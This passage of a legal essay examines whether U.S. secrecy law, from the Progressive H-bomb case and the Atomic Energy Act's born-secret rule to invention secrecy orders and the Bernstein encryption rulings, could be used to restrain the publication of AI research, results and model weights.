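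Warren did require some proof of harm. He concluded that he would have granted the injunction even without the Act, because publication would probably cause the direct, immediate and irreparable injury that Justice Potter Stewart had described in 1971. His order therefore depends less on the Act than people often suppose, and more on whether he was right about the harm.

### Technical details and public debate

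Warren saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details of the bomb in order to debate nuclear policy. The government wanted to remove only those passages, and he thought the magazine could make its argument without them.

But the details were Morland's evidence. He and Knoll wanted to show that the secrecy system did not work, and readers could not easily assess the claim that an amateur had found the secret without seeing what he found. Warren's approach also has judges decide which facts citizens need, a choice the First Amendment normally leaves to speakers and readers. Still, it is hard to see why most readers needed an accurate weapon design, so this part of the opinion is somewhat persuasive.

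It would be a much weaker argument for letting the government suppress a measurement of AI progress. People can debate whether AI should write most of a laboratory's code without knowing how to train the model, but they need the figures to debate sensibly how much AI is speeding up research.

### The finding of irreparable harm

Warren found that publication "will result in" irreparable damage by helping more countries build hydrogen bombs, but he was far more tentative about how this would happen. He wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide and that a country would still need a large industrial base and many skilled scientists. He thought the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized country move faster by sparing it some unproductive approaches.

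That is a prediction about several later decisions by a foreign government, and it is hard to reconcile with Stewart's requirement that damage "surely" follow. The danger is also much less immediate than that of a submarine waiting for a troopship. Warren's best answer was that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test, and that a few more years without a sixth might be valuable. He was also right that publishing a design is irreversible, but that does not show that the resulting damage would be direct and immediate, which the government had to prove.

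Officials who wanted to suppress an AI training method would probably make Warren's argument about blind alleys. If judges accepted it, they could restrain almost any useful technical publication, since one of the main purposes of scientific writing is to help others avoid blind alleys.

### The cost of a mistake

Warren's final argument was about the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that error, while wrongly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He reasoned that people must be alive to exercise any other right, and that most judges forced to choose would protect life first.

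This compares the worst result of publication with an ordinary result of restraint, without considering how likely each is. Even Learned Hand's formula requires a judge to discount a danger by its improbability, but Warren never estimated the chance that this article would lead to a nuclear war.

He also overlooked the possibility that a restraint could itself damage security. The department's rules barred its weapons experts from confirming or denying published accounts of bomb design. By suing, the government publicly signaled that Morland's account deserved attention. Defense Secretary Harold Brown then swore in a public affidavit that Morland had correctly described the basic principles in general terms. Scientists at Argonne and Livermore complained that such affidavits were themselves a serious breach of security. The government would face the same problem if it sued over an AI method,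 because competitors would learn from the lawsuit which method worked.

### The library shelves and the Hansen letter

Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a report on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory library. The government had declassified this report and another by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of the two reports revealed all three concepts in Morland's article. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because the information was now public.

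Warren refused on June 15, in a second opinion also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He held that a mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain, and said he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read them. He relied on an appeals court ruling that classified information is not public until officials disclose it. That ruling concerned a book by a former intelligence officer who had signed a secrecy agreement, whereas Morland had made no such promise. The magazine also pointed to recent articles in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Fusion* magazine, but Warren dismissed them as speculative, distinguishing between mentioning many ideas that might matter and specifying the three that did.

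The higher courts would not speed up the magazine's appeal because its lawyers had given up the right to a quick hearing. While the appeal was pending, Chuck Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to Senator Charles Percy. In his letter of August 27, Hansen explained how much he had deduced from public sources and included his own bomb design. The design was less accurate than Morland's, which he had not seen.

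The Department of Energy declared the letter classified and got a court order against *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley. On September 16 the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter anyway. The government then dropped both lawsuits as moot, meaning a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. On October 1 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit issued its decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), which consists of the single word "dismissed". Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

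The injunction had kept the article out of print for about six months, and the defendants spent about $250,000 on legal fees. In a September 1980 settlement, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone, but Warren refused to remove his orders from the record.

### Why the born-secret rule remains untested

The dismissal left the main constitutional question open. Warren had not expressly discussed whether privately generated information can be secret from birth, although the House committee thought he had arguably accepted the idea tacitly. His ruling was a trial judge's preliminary injunction, which binds no other court.

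New cases are rare because people usually comply. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine made the cuts and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies agreed to the Commission's request to stop private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges. Quist counts the *Progressive* case as the government's only lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply, but his count omits the brief action against the Berkeley students.

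Officials may also have preferred to leave the law untested. At a hearing in 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey suggested the threat of using the Act was a more important weapon than the Act itself. The department's lawyer, Eric Fygi, answered that this "may very well be true", though he denied it was a deliberate policy.

Since 1998 the department's rules have required the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary to decide personally, in writing, before officials treat privately generated information as Restricted Data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the information was secret all along, but it gives a private author some protection from junior officials. The secretary first used the power in June 2001, for a process that separates isotopes with lasers. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) gave this as the latest known example and called the policy "constitutionally questionable".

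### Whether Congress could write the same rule for AI research

If Congress passed an "AI Restricted Data" law, courts would have to decide whether to enforce it, and the nuclear law would be a poor precedent. No appeals court has upheld the born-secret rule for private speech, and AI research differs from weapon design in ways that matter under the First Amendment.

Weapon design is a narrow subject, but the rest of the nuclear definition is much broader. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a New York bar association committee, objected that the law restricted an entire science. He pointed out that Congress had not done this to electronics, chemistry or aircraft, which mattered just as much to national security. AI research has more in common with those fields than with bomb design. The draft treaty text *Article VIII* shows how broad a definition might have to be. Its "Restricted Research"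 includes better methods for creating the most advanced models, training methods suited to consumer hardware, any approach to AI beyond machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. A mathematician or chip designer could easily do such work without thinking it dangerous. An American law in similar terms would be open to the magazine's 1979 objections that the law was vague and too broad.

When Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, the government already controlled nearly all American knowledge of atomic weapons, so the law largely continued existing secrecy. AI researchers, by contrast, have already published much of their field's foundation, including the transformer, the design behind most language models, which Google researchers described in 2017. Private companies developed many of the newer methods and decide for themselves which to keep confidential. A born-secret rule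 could still protect an unpublished technique known to a few laboratories, but it could do little to restrict the public knowledge behind it.

Publishing AI research could lead to harm less directly than publishing a hydrogen bomb design, but possibly sooner. An accurate hydrogen bomb design is useful mainly for making a hydrogen bomb, while a better training method might improve a medical model, a coding assistant or a cyberweapon. For a publication to cause a disaster, a rival would have to adopt the method, build a more capable system and then misuse it or lose control of it. But a country that wants a hydrogen bomb needs nuclear material and years of industrial work, while a laboratory that already owns enough chips might try a new training method within weeks. The government could reasonably argue that publishing the method would have faster effects than Morland's article.

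A case from 1940 is a strong historical argument for keeping some results secret, as well as methods. Scientists in the United States voluntarily withheld a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. It showed that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. According to Quist, German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. But the carbon measurement resolved a precise engineering question, and a rival would learn much less about what to do next from a curve showing that OpenAI's models are improving.

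Secrecy can reveal the existence of the research it is meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading nuclear scientists had stopped publishing in American and British journals. He concluded that the Americans had made the research secret and urged Stalin to start building a bomb. If American laboratories all stopped publishing loss curves in the same month, foreign competitors might draw a similar conclusion.

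The speed of rediscovery is harder to compare. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged his students for years to design a working hydrogen bomb, and none succeeded. Morland and Hansen then separately worked out much of the design. No single figure describes how quickly AI laboratories rediscover one another's methods, and some techniques may stay secret for a long time. Measurements are easier to duplicate, because each laboratory can test its own models. Anthropic published its own loss curve less than two weeks after OpenAI, so an order against OpenAI alone would have kept little from the public for long.

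A law that made "all data concerning" AI research secret from birth would therefore probably fail, because it would cover a vast amount of harmless speech and researchers could not know in advance which results they were allowed to discuss. A rule limited to specified, unpublished methods would be easier to defend, but the government should still have to prove what each disclosure would do. In 1953 even the Atomic Energy Commission's director of classification, J. G. Beckerly, wanted to release more about "what can be done" in a reactor core without revealing "precisely how". A ban on AI progress measurements would be stricter than the policy he recommended for nuclear reactors.

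### Nuclear facts inside AI models

Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the existing Act may already apply to some AI systems because of what they can reveal about nuclear weapons. If a model answers a question with instructions for building a nuclear weapon, they write, the answer may communicate Restricted Data even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources, much as Morland had done by hand.

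They distinguish between models by who controls access. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the dangerous answers would be secret. If a company releases the weights, users can remove or avoid most filters. The weights themselves might be born secret if someone could extract nuclear weapons information from them. On this theory, the attorney general could ask a court to stop the release under the same section of the Act that Warren applied in 1979.

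The government would still have to show that the developer had reason to believe the information would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson observe that Warren largely inferred that reason to believe from the danger of the article. They add that an AI company's own safety warnings could count against it. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that advanced models were substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons.

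Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability for a model that gives out such information, which seems too confident. *The Progressive* was dealing with a single article and had received a specific warning from the government. A developer may not know that a particular nuclear fact can be recovered from billions of numbers, and a general warning about future models is weak evidence that the developer knew. Their argument also relies heavily on Warren's ruling, which they acknowledge is not binding.

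They add that the federal Act might displace state laws on the same danger, including parts of a California bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons. They want the federal government to set clear thresholds and a process for testing models before release. But they doubt that controlling information will work if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments may need to focus on later steps towards a weapon.

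Even if courts accepted the whole argument, the government would gain no general power over research acceleration information. A court might block the release of a model's weights because they contained a bomb design, but the Act would not stop the developer from publishing the model's loss curve or explaining how AI had helped to train it.

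## Private information and information that comes from the government

Restricted Data is unusual in American secrecy law because it may include facts the government never had. In most other secrecy disputes, it matters a great deal where the information came from. Courts often let the government protect information it produced or disclosed in confidence, but they are much less willing to let it stop people from sharing what they found out for themselves.

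### What counts as privately generated

In the definition of privately generated information, government "data" means unpublished data, since anyone may use published data such as a census table. Government "access" includes a security clearance, time on a government computer and anything an official disclosed in confidence.

The test applies to each finding separately. If Anthropic sold software to the Pentagon, its figures on how much code its staff merge would still be privately generated, because the Pentagon contributed nothing to them. Later reporting a finding to an agency doesn't change where it came from.

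No court uses this exact definition, but it combines facts that judges have treated as important. Someone who receives a government secret has often agreed to secrecy in order to see it, while someone who makes a discovery independently starts out free to discuss it. The government can also protect its own secrets by controlling who sees them, but it can usually keep a private discovery secret only by silencing the discoverer.

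When information originates privately, the government can't argue that the speaker is breaking a confidence, so it has to rely entirely on the harm that publication would cause. The speaker may still lose, because the danger of a publication doesn't depend on who produced the information. A training method that would help a hostile army is just as useful to it whether the Pentagon or a start-up invented it.

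### The scope of ordinary classification

The government classifies most of its secrets under President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets four conditions. An official with the proper authority must decide to classify the information. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. It must concern a listed subject. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

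AI research would easily qualify by subject, since the list includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security, but a laboratory's own findings fail the ownership condition. The order includes that condition in its definition of "information", so a purely private fact isn't "information" under the order.

"Control" is the vaguest word in the condition. A 1995 White House order defined it as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. The 2009 order has no such definition, so an official might argue that a laboratory's results come under government control once the government regulates the laboratory. This argument is weak because power over a company is different from power over everything the company knows. It is also circular if the only control the official can point to is the classification itself.

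The order also bars officials from classifying information to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment, and from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. But the order provides that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. An AI developer could cite these limits as evidence that an official acted improperly, but it would need another legal basis to sue.

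The order's penalties apply to federal employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. An independent laboratory is none of these, although it could become a licensee if Congress required AI developers to hold licences. Even then, the ownership condition would protect the laboratory's private findings.

A president could delete the condition without asking Congress. Officials could then mark more documents secret, but the change would not by itself create a crime or give a court power to silence a private researcher. The government would need a statute for that. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act that would let agencies classify dangerous AI research done outside government. They concede that using it to block publication would be a "classic prior restraint", and that the government might have to convince a court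 that misaligned AI poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

### What a witness already knew

The leading case on a speaker's own knowledge is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990). Smith, a Florida newspaper reporter, had learned of alleged misconduct in the local prosecutor's office and sheriff's department. A special prosecutor called him before a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide in secret whether to bring criminal charges, and the prosecutor's staff warned him that revealing his testimony could lead to prosecution. After the grand jury finished, Smith wanted to write a news story and perhaps a book, so he sued.

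The Court ruled unanimously for Smith. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that Smith had been free to say what he knew before Florida called him to testify, and that the state could not then permanently bar him from repeating it. Otherwise officials could silence people who knew about official misconduct by making them testify about it.

Florida relied on *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), in which the Court let a judge bar a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. Rehnquist distinguished that case because the newspaper had learned its facts through the court's own process, while Smith had learned his before the proceedings began. He wrote that the state may punish the publication of lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance only to further an interest "of the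 highest order".

None of Florida's reasons met that standard. Once the investigation was over, Florida no longer needed to keep it secret from suspects to stop them from fleeing. Witnesses who feared retaliation could keep quiet about their own testimony, and Florida already had laws against perjury and witness tampering. Protecting the reputations of people the grand jury had cleared was a substantial interest, but not enough to justify banning true speech. The Court also noted that only 14 other states imposed a similar duty on witnesses. Florida could still forbid a witness to reveal someone else's testimony.

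In a separate opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia doubted that a state could stop witnesses from disclosing what they knew before testifying, even while the grand jury was sitting. But he thought the state might have good reasons to keep confidential the fact that Smith had told the grand jury certain things, which he called "in a way information of the State's own creation".

The distinction would be useful if Congress required OpenAI to report its loss curve to an agency. OpenAI could still publish the curve, because it had the figures before it reported them. The agency would have a better claim to keep secret its own questions, or an analysis that used competitors' confidential figures to compare them with OpenAI.

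*Butterworth* has limits as a precedent for AI developers. Smith wanted to write about official misconduct, which is among the most protected subjects, and the ban on his speech was permanent. Florida also had no national security argument. A government trying to suppress a dangerous training method would claim an interest of the highest order, and a court might agree.

### Counting the government's secret requests

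The most important recent case on information that comes from the government is the Ninth Circuit's *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), which the government won. It concerned national security letters and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A national security letter is an FBI demand for customer records, such as who contacted whom, but not for the content of messages. Orders under the Act can also demand content, and those for surveillance inside the country usually need approval from a special court. Recipients generally have to keep both kinds of demand secret. For a letter, a senior FBI official must first certify that disclosure may cause one of four harms, such as a danger to national security or interference with an investigation.

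In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft "Transparency Report" that gave the exact number of national security letters and surveillance orders it had received in the second half of 2013. The FBI replied in September that the numbers were classified. By then the government was letting companies publish broad ranges, and Congress wrote a less restrictive version into law in 2015. The narrowest range covers 100 requests, and the ranges start at zero. A company that had received a few surveillance orders but no letters therefore could not say it had received no letters.

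The appeals court applied strict scrutiny because the restriction depended on what Twitter wanted to say, but it still upheld the restriction. Judge Daniel Bress wrote that the classified evidence had helped the judges see the danger. Exact counts could help adversaries work out which services the government was watching and which were safer to use. Twitter's outside lawyers never saw this evidence. Judge Lawrence VanDyke agreed with the result but thought an FBI official's unclassified statement was enough to justify it.

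Twitter also argued that it should have had the procedural safeguards that courts require when the government licenses speech, which date from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The judges replied that those safeguards were a response to traditional censorship, whereas Twitter wanted to disclose information the government had sent it confidentially as part of a legitimate process. The judges thought restrictions on disclosing such information were less dangerous to free speech. They added that Twitter had received considerable procedural protection anyway, including some of the safeguards envisaged in *Freedman*.

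Earlier courts were more careful about safeguards. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York held that the FBI must go to court promptly if the recipient of a national security letter objects to staying silent. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit upheld the secrecy rules for individual letters without deciding whether the Constitution required those safeguards, because it found that the amended statute already provided them.

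The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had supported Twitter in court, called the 2023 ruling "a new low in judicial deference to classification and national security". One of its objections, that companies like Twitter are unwilling participants in these investigations, is hard to answer. The newspaper in *Rhinehart* had asked for the evidence it received, whereas Twitter received secret information because the FBI sent it. Still, the FBI's demands were the government's own acts, and secret surveillance would be very difficult if a company could announce each demand as it arrived.

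The court's reason for dispensing with the licensing safeguards doesn't apply to a laboratory's count of its own research speed-up, such as Anthropic's eightfold coding figure. That figure counts code that Anthropic's own contributors merged, whereas each item in Twitter's total was a confidential government demand. A company can't escape the ruling just by saying that it compiled the number itself, because Twitter also did its own counting.

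The government could still use the rest of the opinion, which binds trial judges in San Francisco. In it, the court gave considerable weight to officials' predictions about how adversaries would use a number if it were published. But the FBI was predicting the effect of disclosures about its own surveillance, which it knows better than anyone else. An official predicting what a Chinese laboratory would do with OpenAI's loss curve would have no such advantage, and independent AI researchers could challenge the prediction in open court.

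The answer would change if a laboratory wanted to publish how many times an agency had secretly demanded its training records. If a statute made the demands secret, that count would be very similar to Twitter's report.

### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government restrict information that it had no part in producing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* calls it remarkable that the law applies to a patent application that a private inventor produced and owns entirely. The Act made permanent the patent secrecy system that the government had used in both world wars.

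When someone applies for a patent, patent office staff compare the application with a list of sensitive technologies and send possible matches to a defence agency or another interested agency. If the agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. The current list is classified, and a 1971 version included solar generators and inflatable boats (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*), so an inventor may have no warning that an application is sensitive.

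Some secrecy orders only restrict exports, while others require secure storage and forbid all disclosure. An order lasts a year in peacetime, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who willfully violates one can lose the patent rights and face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The inventor can ask the patent office to lift the order and then appeal to the secretary of commerce, but may not know why the government imposed it.

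*Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), reports 6,543 secrecy orders in force in February 2026, up from 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024. Very few involve private inventors. Officials call those "John Doe" orders, and Hansen counted 18 in fiscal 2025. Patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show that the number varies a lot, from 29 in fiscal 2021 to one in 2022 and none in 2024, even though the government imposed 356 new orders in 2024, nearly three times as many as the year before.

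The Invention Secrecy Act has survived with so little challenge partly because most orders cover inventions that the government sponsored, so the government is mainly restricting its own information. The Federation of American Scientists has called the John Doe orders, which cover privately developed inventions, "constitutionally suspect" because they are prior restraints on private citizens and businesses.

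The Invention Secrecy Act offers compensation for damage that a secrecy order causes. Once the patent office finds the invention otherwise patentable, the inventor can file a claim with the agency that requested secrecy. If they can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. An inventor can also wait until the government lifts the order and the patent issues, then sue without filing a claim first. Either way, the inventor has to prove a loss, which is difficult for a product that the order kept off the market. The House committee that studied the system in 1980 described the right to compensation as "more illusory than real".

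Even generous compensation would not resolve the First Amendment objection. The Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays a fair price, but it has no similar rule for speech. Payment for lost sales also does not help readers who wanted to learn about the invention.

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic came closest to testing that objection. They had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, and the government imposed a secrecy order on their patent application. After it lifted the order, they sued the Air Force for compensation and argued that the Act violated the First Amendment. In 2015 a federal judge in Michigan refused to consider the speech claim because the order had ended and the injury was in the past. The case settled that December for $63,000.

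An inventor can also sue too early, when nobody can be sure that an order is coming. One who sues while an order is in force must litigate largely in secret, and the government may ask the court to dismiss the case to protect state secrets. Nestor still thinks suing during an active order is the best route, and found only two relevant cases in which an inventor had raised a First Amendment claim, though others may be under seal.

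Nestor also sees support for inventors in *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), where a man asked a court to impose secrecy on his own uranium-separation process after the government declined to do so. The judge called the danger from someone reading his application "too remote and generalized". But the judge was deciding whether Farag had a personal stake that entitled him to sue, so the remark is weak evidence of how a court would treat a secrecy order that an agency had requested.

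Nestor's broader and more convincing conclusion is that the Act is probably valid as a whole, because some inventions are dangerous enough to justify secrecy, but that an order against a particular private inventor could be unconstitutional. The government's best additional argument is that the inventor chose to apply for a patent, a valuable monopoly that only the government can grant. That would justify withholding the patent, but it is a much weaker reason for forbidding the inventor to talk about the invention.

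The Act mainly exposes AI laboratories' methods to secrecy orders. A patent application must explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make and use it, so a laboratory that tries to patent a training technique must give the government a full description of it. Experimental results such as a loss curve are not inventions, but secrecy orders typically also cover "material information" relevant to the application. An order on a technique might therefore stop the laboratory from publishing how much time the technique saved.

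A company can avoid the risk of a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. It can also publish first and apply later, since US law generally gives inventors a year to file after their own disclosure, but it may lose patent rights abroad. The director of the National Security Agency once acknowledged that a secrecy order would have been impossible if an inventor had published in an academic journal instead of applying for a patent.

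### Findings with mixed origins

Many findings about AI will have both private and government sources. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI showed the government what its GPT-5.6 model could do before launching it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Suppose an agency then tested such a model and found that it could automate much of an AI researcher's job. Under the reasoning in *Butterworth*, the company could still publish its own earlier measurements. The agency could classify its test questions and results because it produced them.

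The difficult case is when the company repeats the test. If it designs its own version from public research, the new result is its own. If it copies secret questions or follows a lead from a confidential briefing, the government can argue that the result derives from government information. Dated records of what the company knew before the test would be valuable evidence. The testing agreement would be too, since the company may have promised to keep more secret than the classification rules require.

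A defence contract gives the government a much stronger claim to control information. If the Pentagon pays a laboratory to find out how fast AI agents can improve a weapons program, the laboratory produces the answer "for" the government, and officials can classify it even though they did none of the work. Executive Order 13526 also requires contractors who believe a finding should be classified to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

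The information a government contract covers should depend on what the government paid for. A laboratory that sells the Pentagon access to an existing model did not develop its training method for the Pentagon. But if its engineers improve the method while working on the contract and then use it in commercial models, the laboratory and the Pentagon could reasonably disagree about who can publish it. The contract's terms on ownership and publication would probably matter more than any general principle.

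Research done on government computers is harder to classify. A federal employee who makes a discovery at work has plainly produced it for the government. A university researcher who borrows time on a government supercomputer hasn't produced the finding for the government, but it still isn't privately generated, because it depended on government access. The researcher's user agreement may require approval before publication. Without such a term, the government's claim is strong if the researcher used secret data stored on the machine, but weak if the government supplied only processors and electricity, much as a public library gains no rights over a book that someone writes at one of its desks.

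The last case is a private finding that an official later calls classified. Suppose METR calculated another acceleration from public loss figures and an agency told it the result was classified. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new and damaging. But the order defines a compilation as a collection of "information", a term that covers only information with the required connection to the government. METR's calculation from OpenAI's published numbers would have no such connection, even after an official called it classified.

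An intelligence agency might already have made the same calculation and classified the result. Its copy could stay classified after METR published, because the order does not automatically declassify a secret when someone discloses identical information without authority. METR could still discuss its own work. But a METR employee with a security clearance who had seen the agency's version would have to be more careful, because confirming that the two matched would reveal something the employee could have learned only from the government's document.

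## Whether algorithms, code and model weights are speech

Even if a laboratory can show that its findings are its own, the government may argue that the laboratory is distributing a tool, not speaking. The government made this argument in the 1990s about encryption software, which turns readable messages into secret ones. Courts mostly answered that source code is speech, but that the government may regulate what the code does. Under that approach, a chart of research results is well protected, but the status of model weights is uncertain.

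### The Justice Department's 1978 memorandum

In 1978, the State Department's weapons export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), required a licence to export cryptographic information as well as cipher machines. Frank Press, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, asked the Justice Department whether this was constitutional. John Harmon, who headed the department's Office of Legal Counsel, answered on May 11 with a memorandum titled *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*. He concluded that the scheme was unconstitutional because it imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas and information without meaningful safeguards.

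When the State Department wanted to revise the rules in 1981, the U.S. Department of Justice returned to the subject in *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*. Its lawyers were most concerned about people with no connection to any foreign enterprise who might publish technical data knowing only that foreigners could take it abroad and use it to make arms. The lawyers considered a licence requirement for such people presumptively unconstitutional, and advised the State Department to narrow the rules before a court had to.

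These opinions advise the executive branch and do not bind judges. The State Department kept requiring licences for cryptographic software for years afterwards. But an AI researcher who posts a training method online, with no foreign partner or customer, closely resembles the person the opinions were meant to protect.

### Daniel Bernstein and Snuffle

As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. It relied on a one-way hash function, which turns an input into a usually shorter output that can't feasibly be used to recover the input. ITAR controlled encryption systems but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd because anyone could use his method to build an encryption system around a publicly available hash function.

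According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Bernstein described his encryption method in a paper with equations and in two programs written in C. He later added English instructions that translated the programs almost word for word. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one and compiled the result.

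In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could post the code to an internet discussion group (Brockmeier 2003, *Bernstein wins, sort of*). The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to "export" the paper, the code or the instructions. He sued in February 1995, and that June, three years after he had first asked, the department said that the paper did not need a licence.

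Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech, writing that she found no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. That December, in a *Memorandum and Order*, she held that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, but she rejected most of his claims that the rules were vague and all of his claims that they were too broad.

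President Bill Clinton had meanwhile moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, whose new rules treated posting encryption code on the internet as an export unless the author took precautions to keep it from leaving the country. The same code could be exported freely in a printed book but not on a floppy disk, though officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that a machine could easily scan. Patel held these rules unconstitutional too in August 1997, but the courts suspended her injunction during the government's appeal.

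### The 1999 ruling and its limits

On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, as expression. She held that the Commerce Department's licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint because it let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and because it lacked the procedural safeguards that courts require.

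Fletcher relied heavily on cryptographers' testimony that they use source code to state their ideas precisely, which she compared to mathematicians using equations or economists using graphs. Source code also helps with peer review, because a colleague can compile it and test whether the method is as secure as its author believes. The government offered no contrary evidence.

The government's lawyers argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine without informing anyone. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program has translated it into object code. More importantly, she wrote that speech does not lose its protection just because it also has a practical function. Computers would soon respond to spoken commands, she noted, and that could not give the government unlimited power over what people say. In a footnote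 she cited *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court considered whether a man could burn his draft card as a protest without first asking whether the fire also served a practical purpose, such as keeping him warm.

The ruling was narrow. Fletcher did not hold that all software is expressive, and she expressed no opinion on object code. She also did not decide whether the rules were content-based, because a licensing scheme that gives officials boundless discretion over expression is unlawful either way. The government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, an argument it would almost certainly make about a powerful AI training method.

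Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to discuss ideas, but he thought its basic purpose was to build an encryption machine, and that most people who obtained it wanted to communicate privately and had no interest in reading it. He would therefore have rejected Bernstein's facial challenge, an attack on the rules as a whole, but he thought Bernstein might well win a narrower case about his own academic work. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but saw merit in Nelson's view, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

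Nelson was probably right about why most people downloaded encryption software. But their reasons have little bearing on scientists who had to ask permission before showing colleagues a program. The licensing rules applied to those scientists as well as to software companies, and Fletcher's opinion is more persuasive on that point.

### How the case ended

The panel's decision never took effect. After the ruling, the U.S. Department of Commerce said its rules would stay in force until the appeals court issued its mandate, the formal order that puts a decision into effect. The government then asked for a rehearing. On September 16, the White House announced a looser encryption policy. Two weeks later, in a short order, the Ninth Circuit granted a rehearing before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999).

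That rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed people to post publicly available encryption source code without prior review, as long as they sent the agency the web address or a copy by the time they posted it. In April the appeals court sent the case back to Patel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

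Bernstein continued his lawsuit because he also objected to the new rules. *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003) reported his lawyers' complaint that authors had to notify both the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency when they published code electronically, but not when they published it on paper. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer, Tony Coppolino, said that officials did not want researchers at conferences to email them every time they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances when she dismissed the case in 2003, without deciding whether the rules then in force were constitutional. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quoted her as saying that he could return to court if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement". The parties did not settle, although some later accounts say they did.

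The withdrawn opinion binds no court, and neither do Patel's trial-court rulings. Lawyers still cite the case often, and OpenAI or Anthropic could use all of Fletcher's reasoning, but they would have to convince a court of it again. Bernstein won more in practice than in law, because researchers could publish encryption code without first obtaining a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) extended this to public object code if the matching source code already qualified.

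### Courts that separated code from what it does

Philip Karn, an engineer, brought a similar case in Washington. He had asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption programs. The department said the book could leave the country without a licence, but a diskette holding the same code could not. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (1995) that no court could review the decision to list the diskette as a weapon, that the decision did not infringe Karn's speech, and that it was lawful under *O'Brien*.

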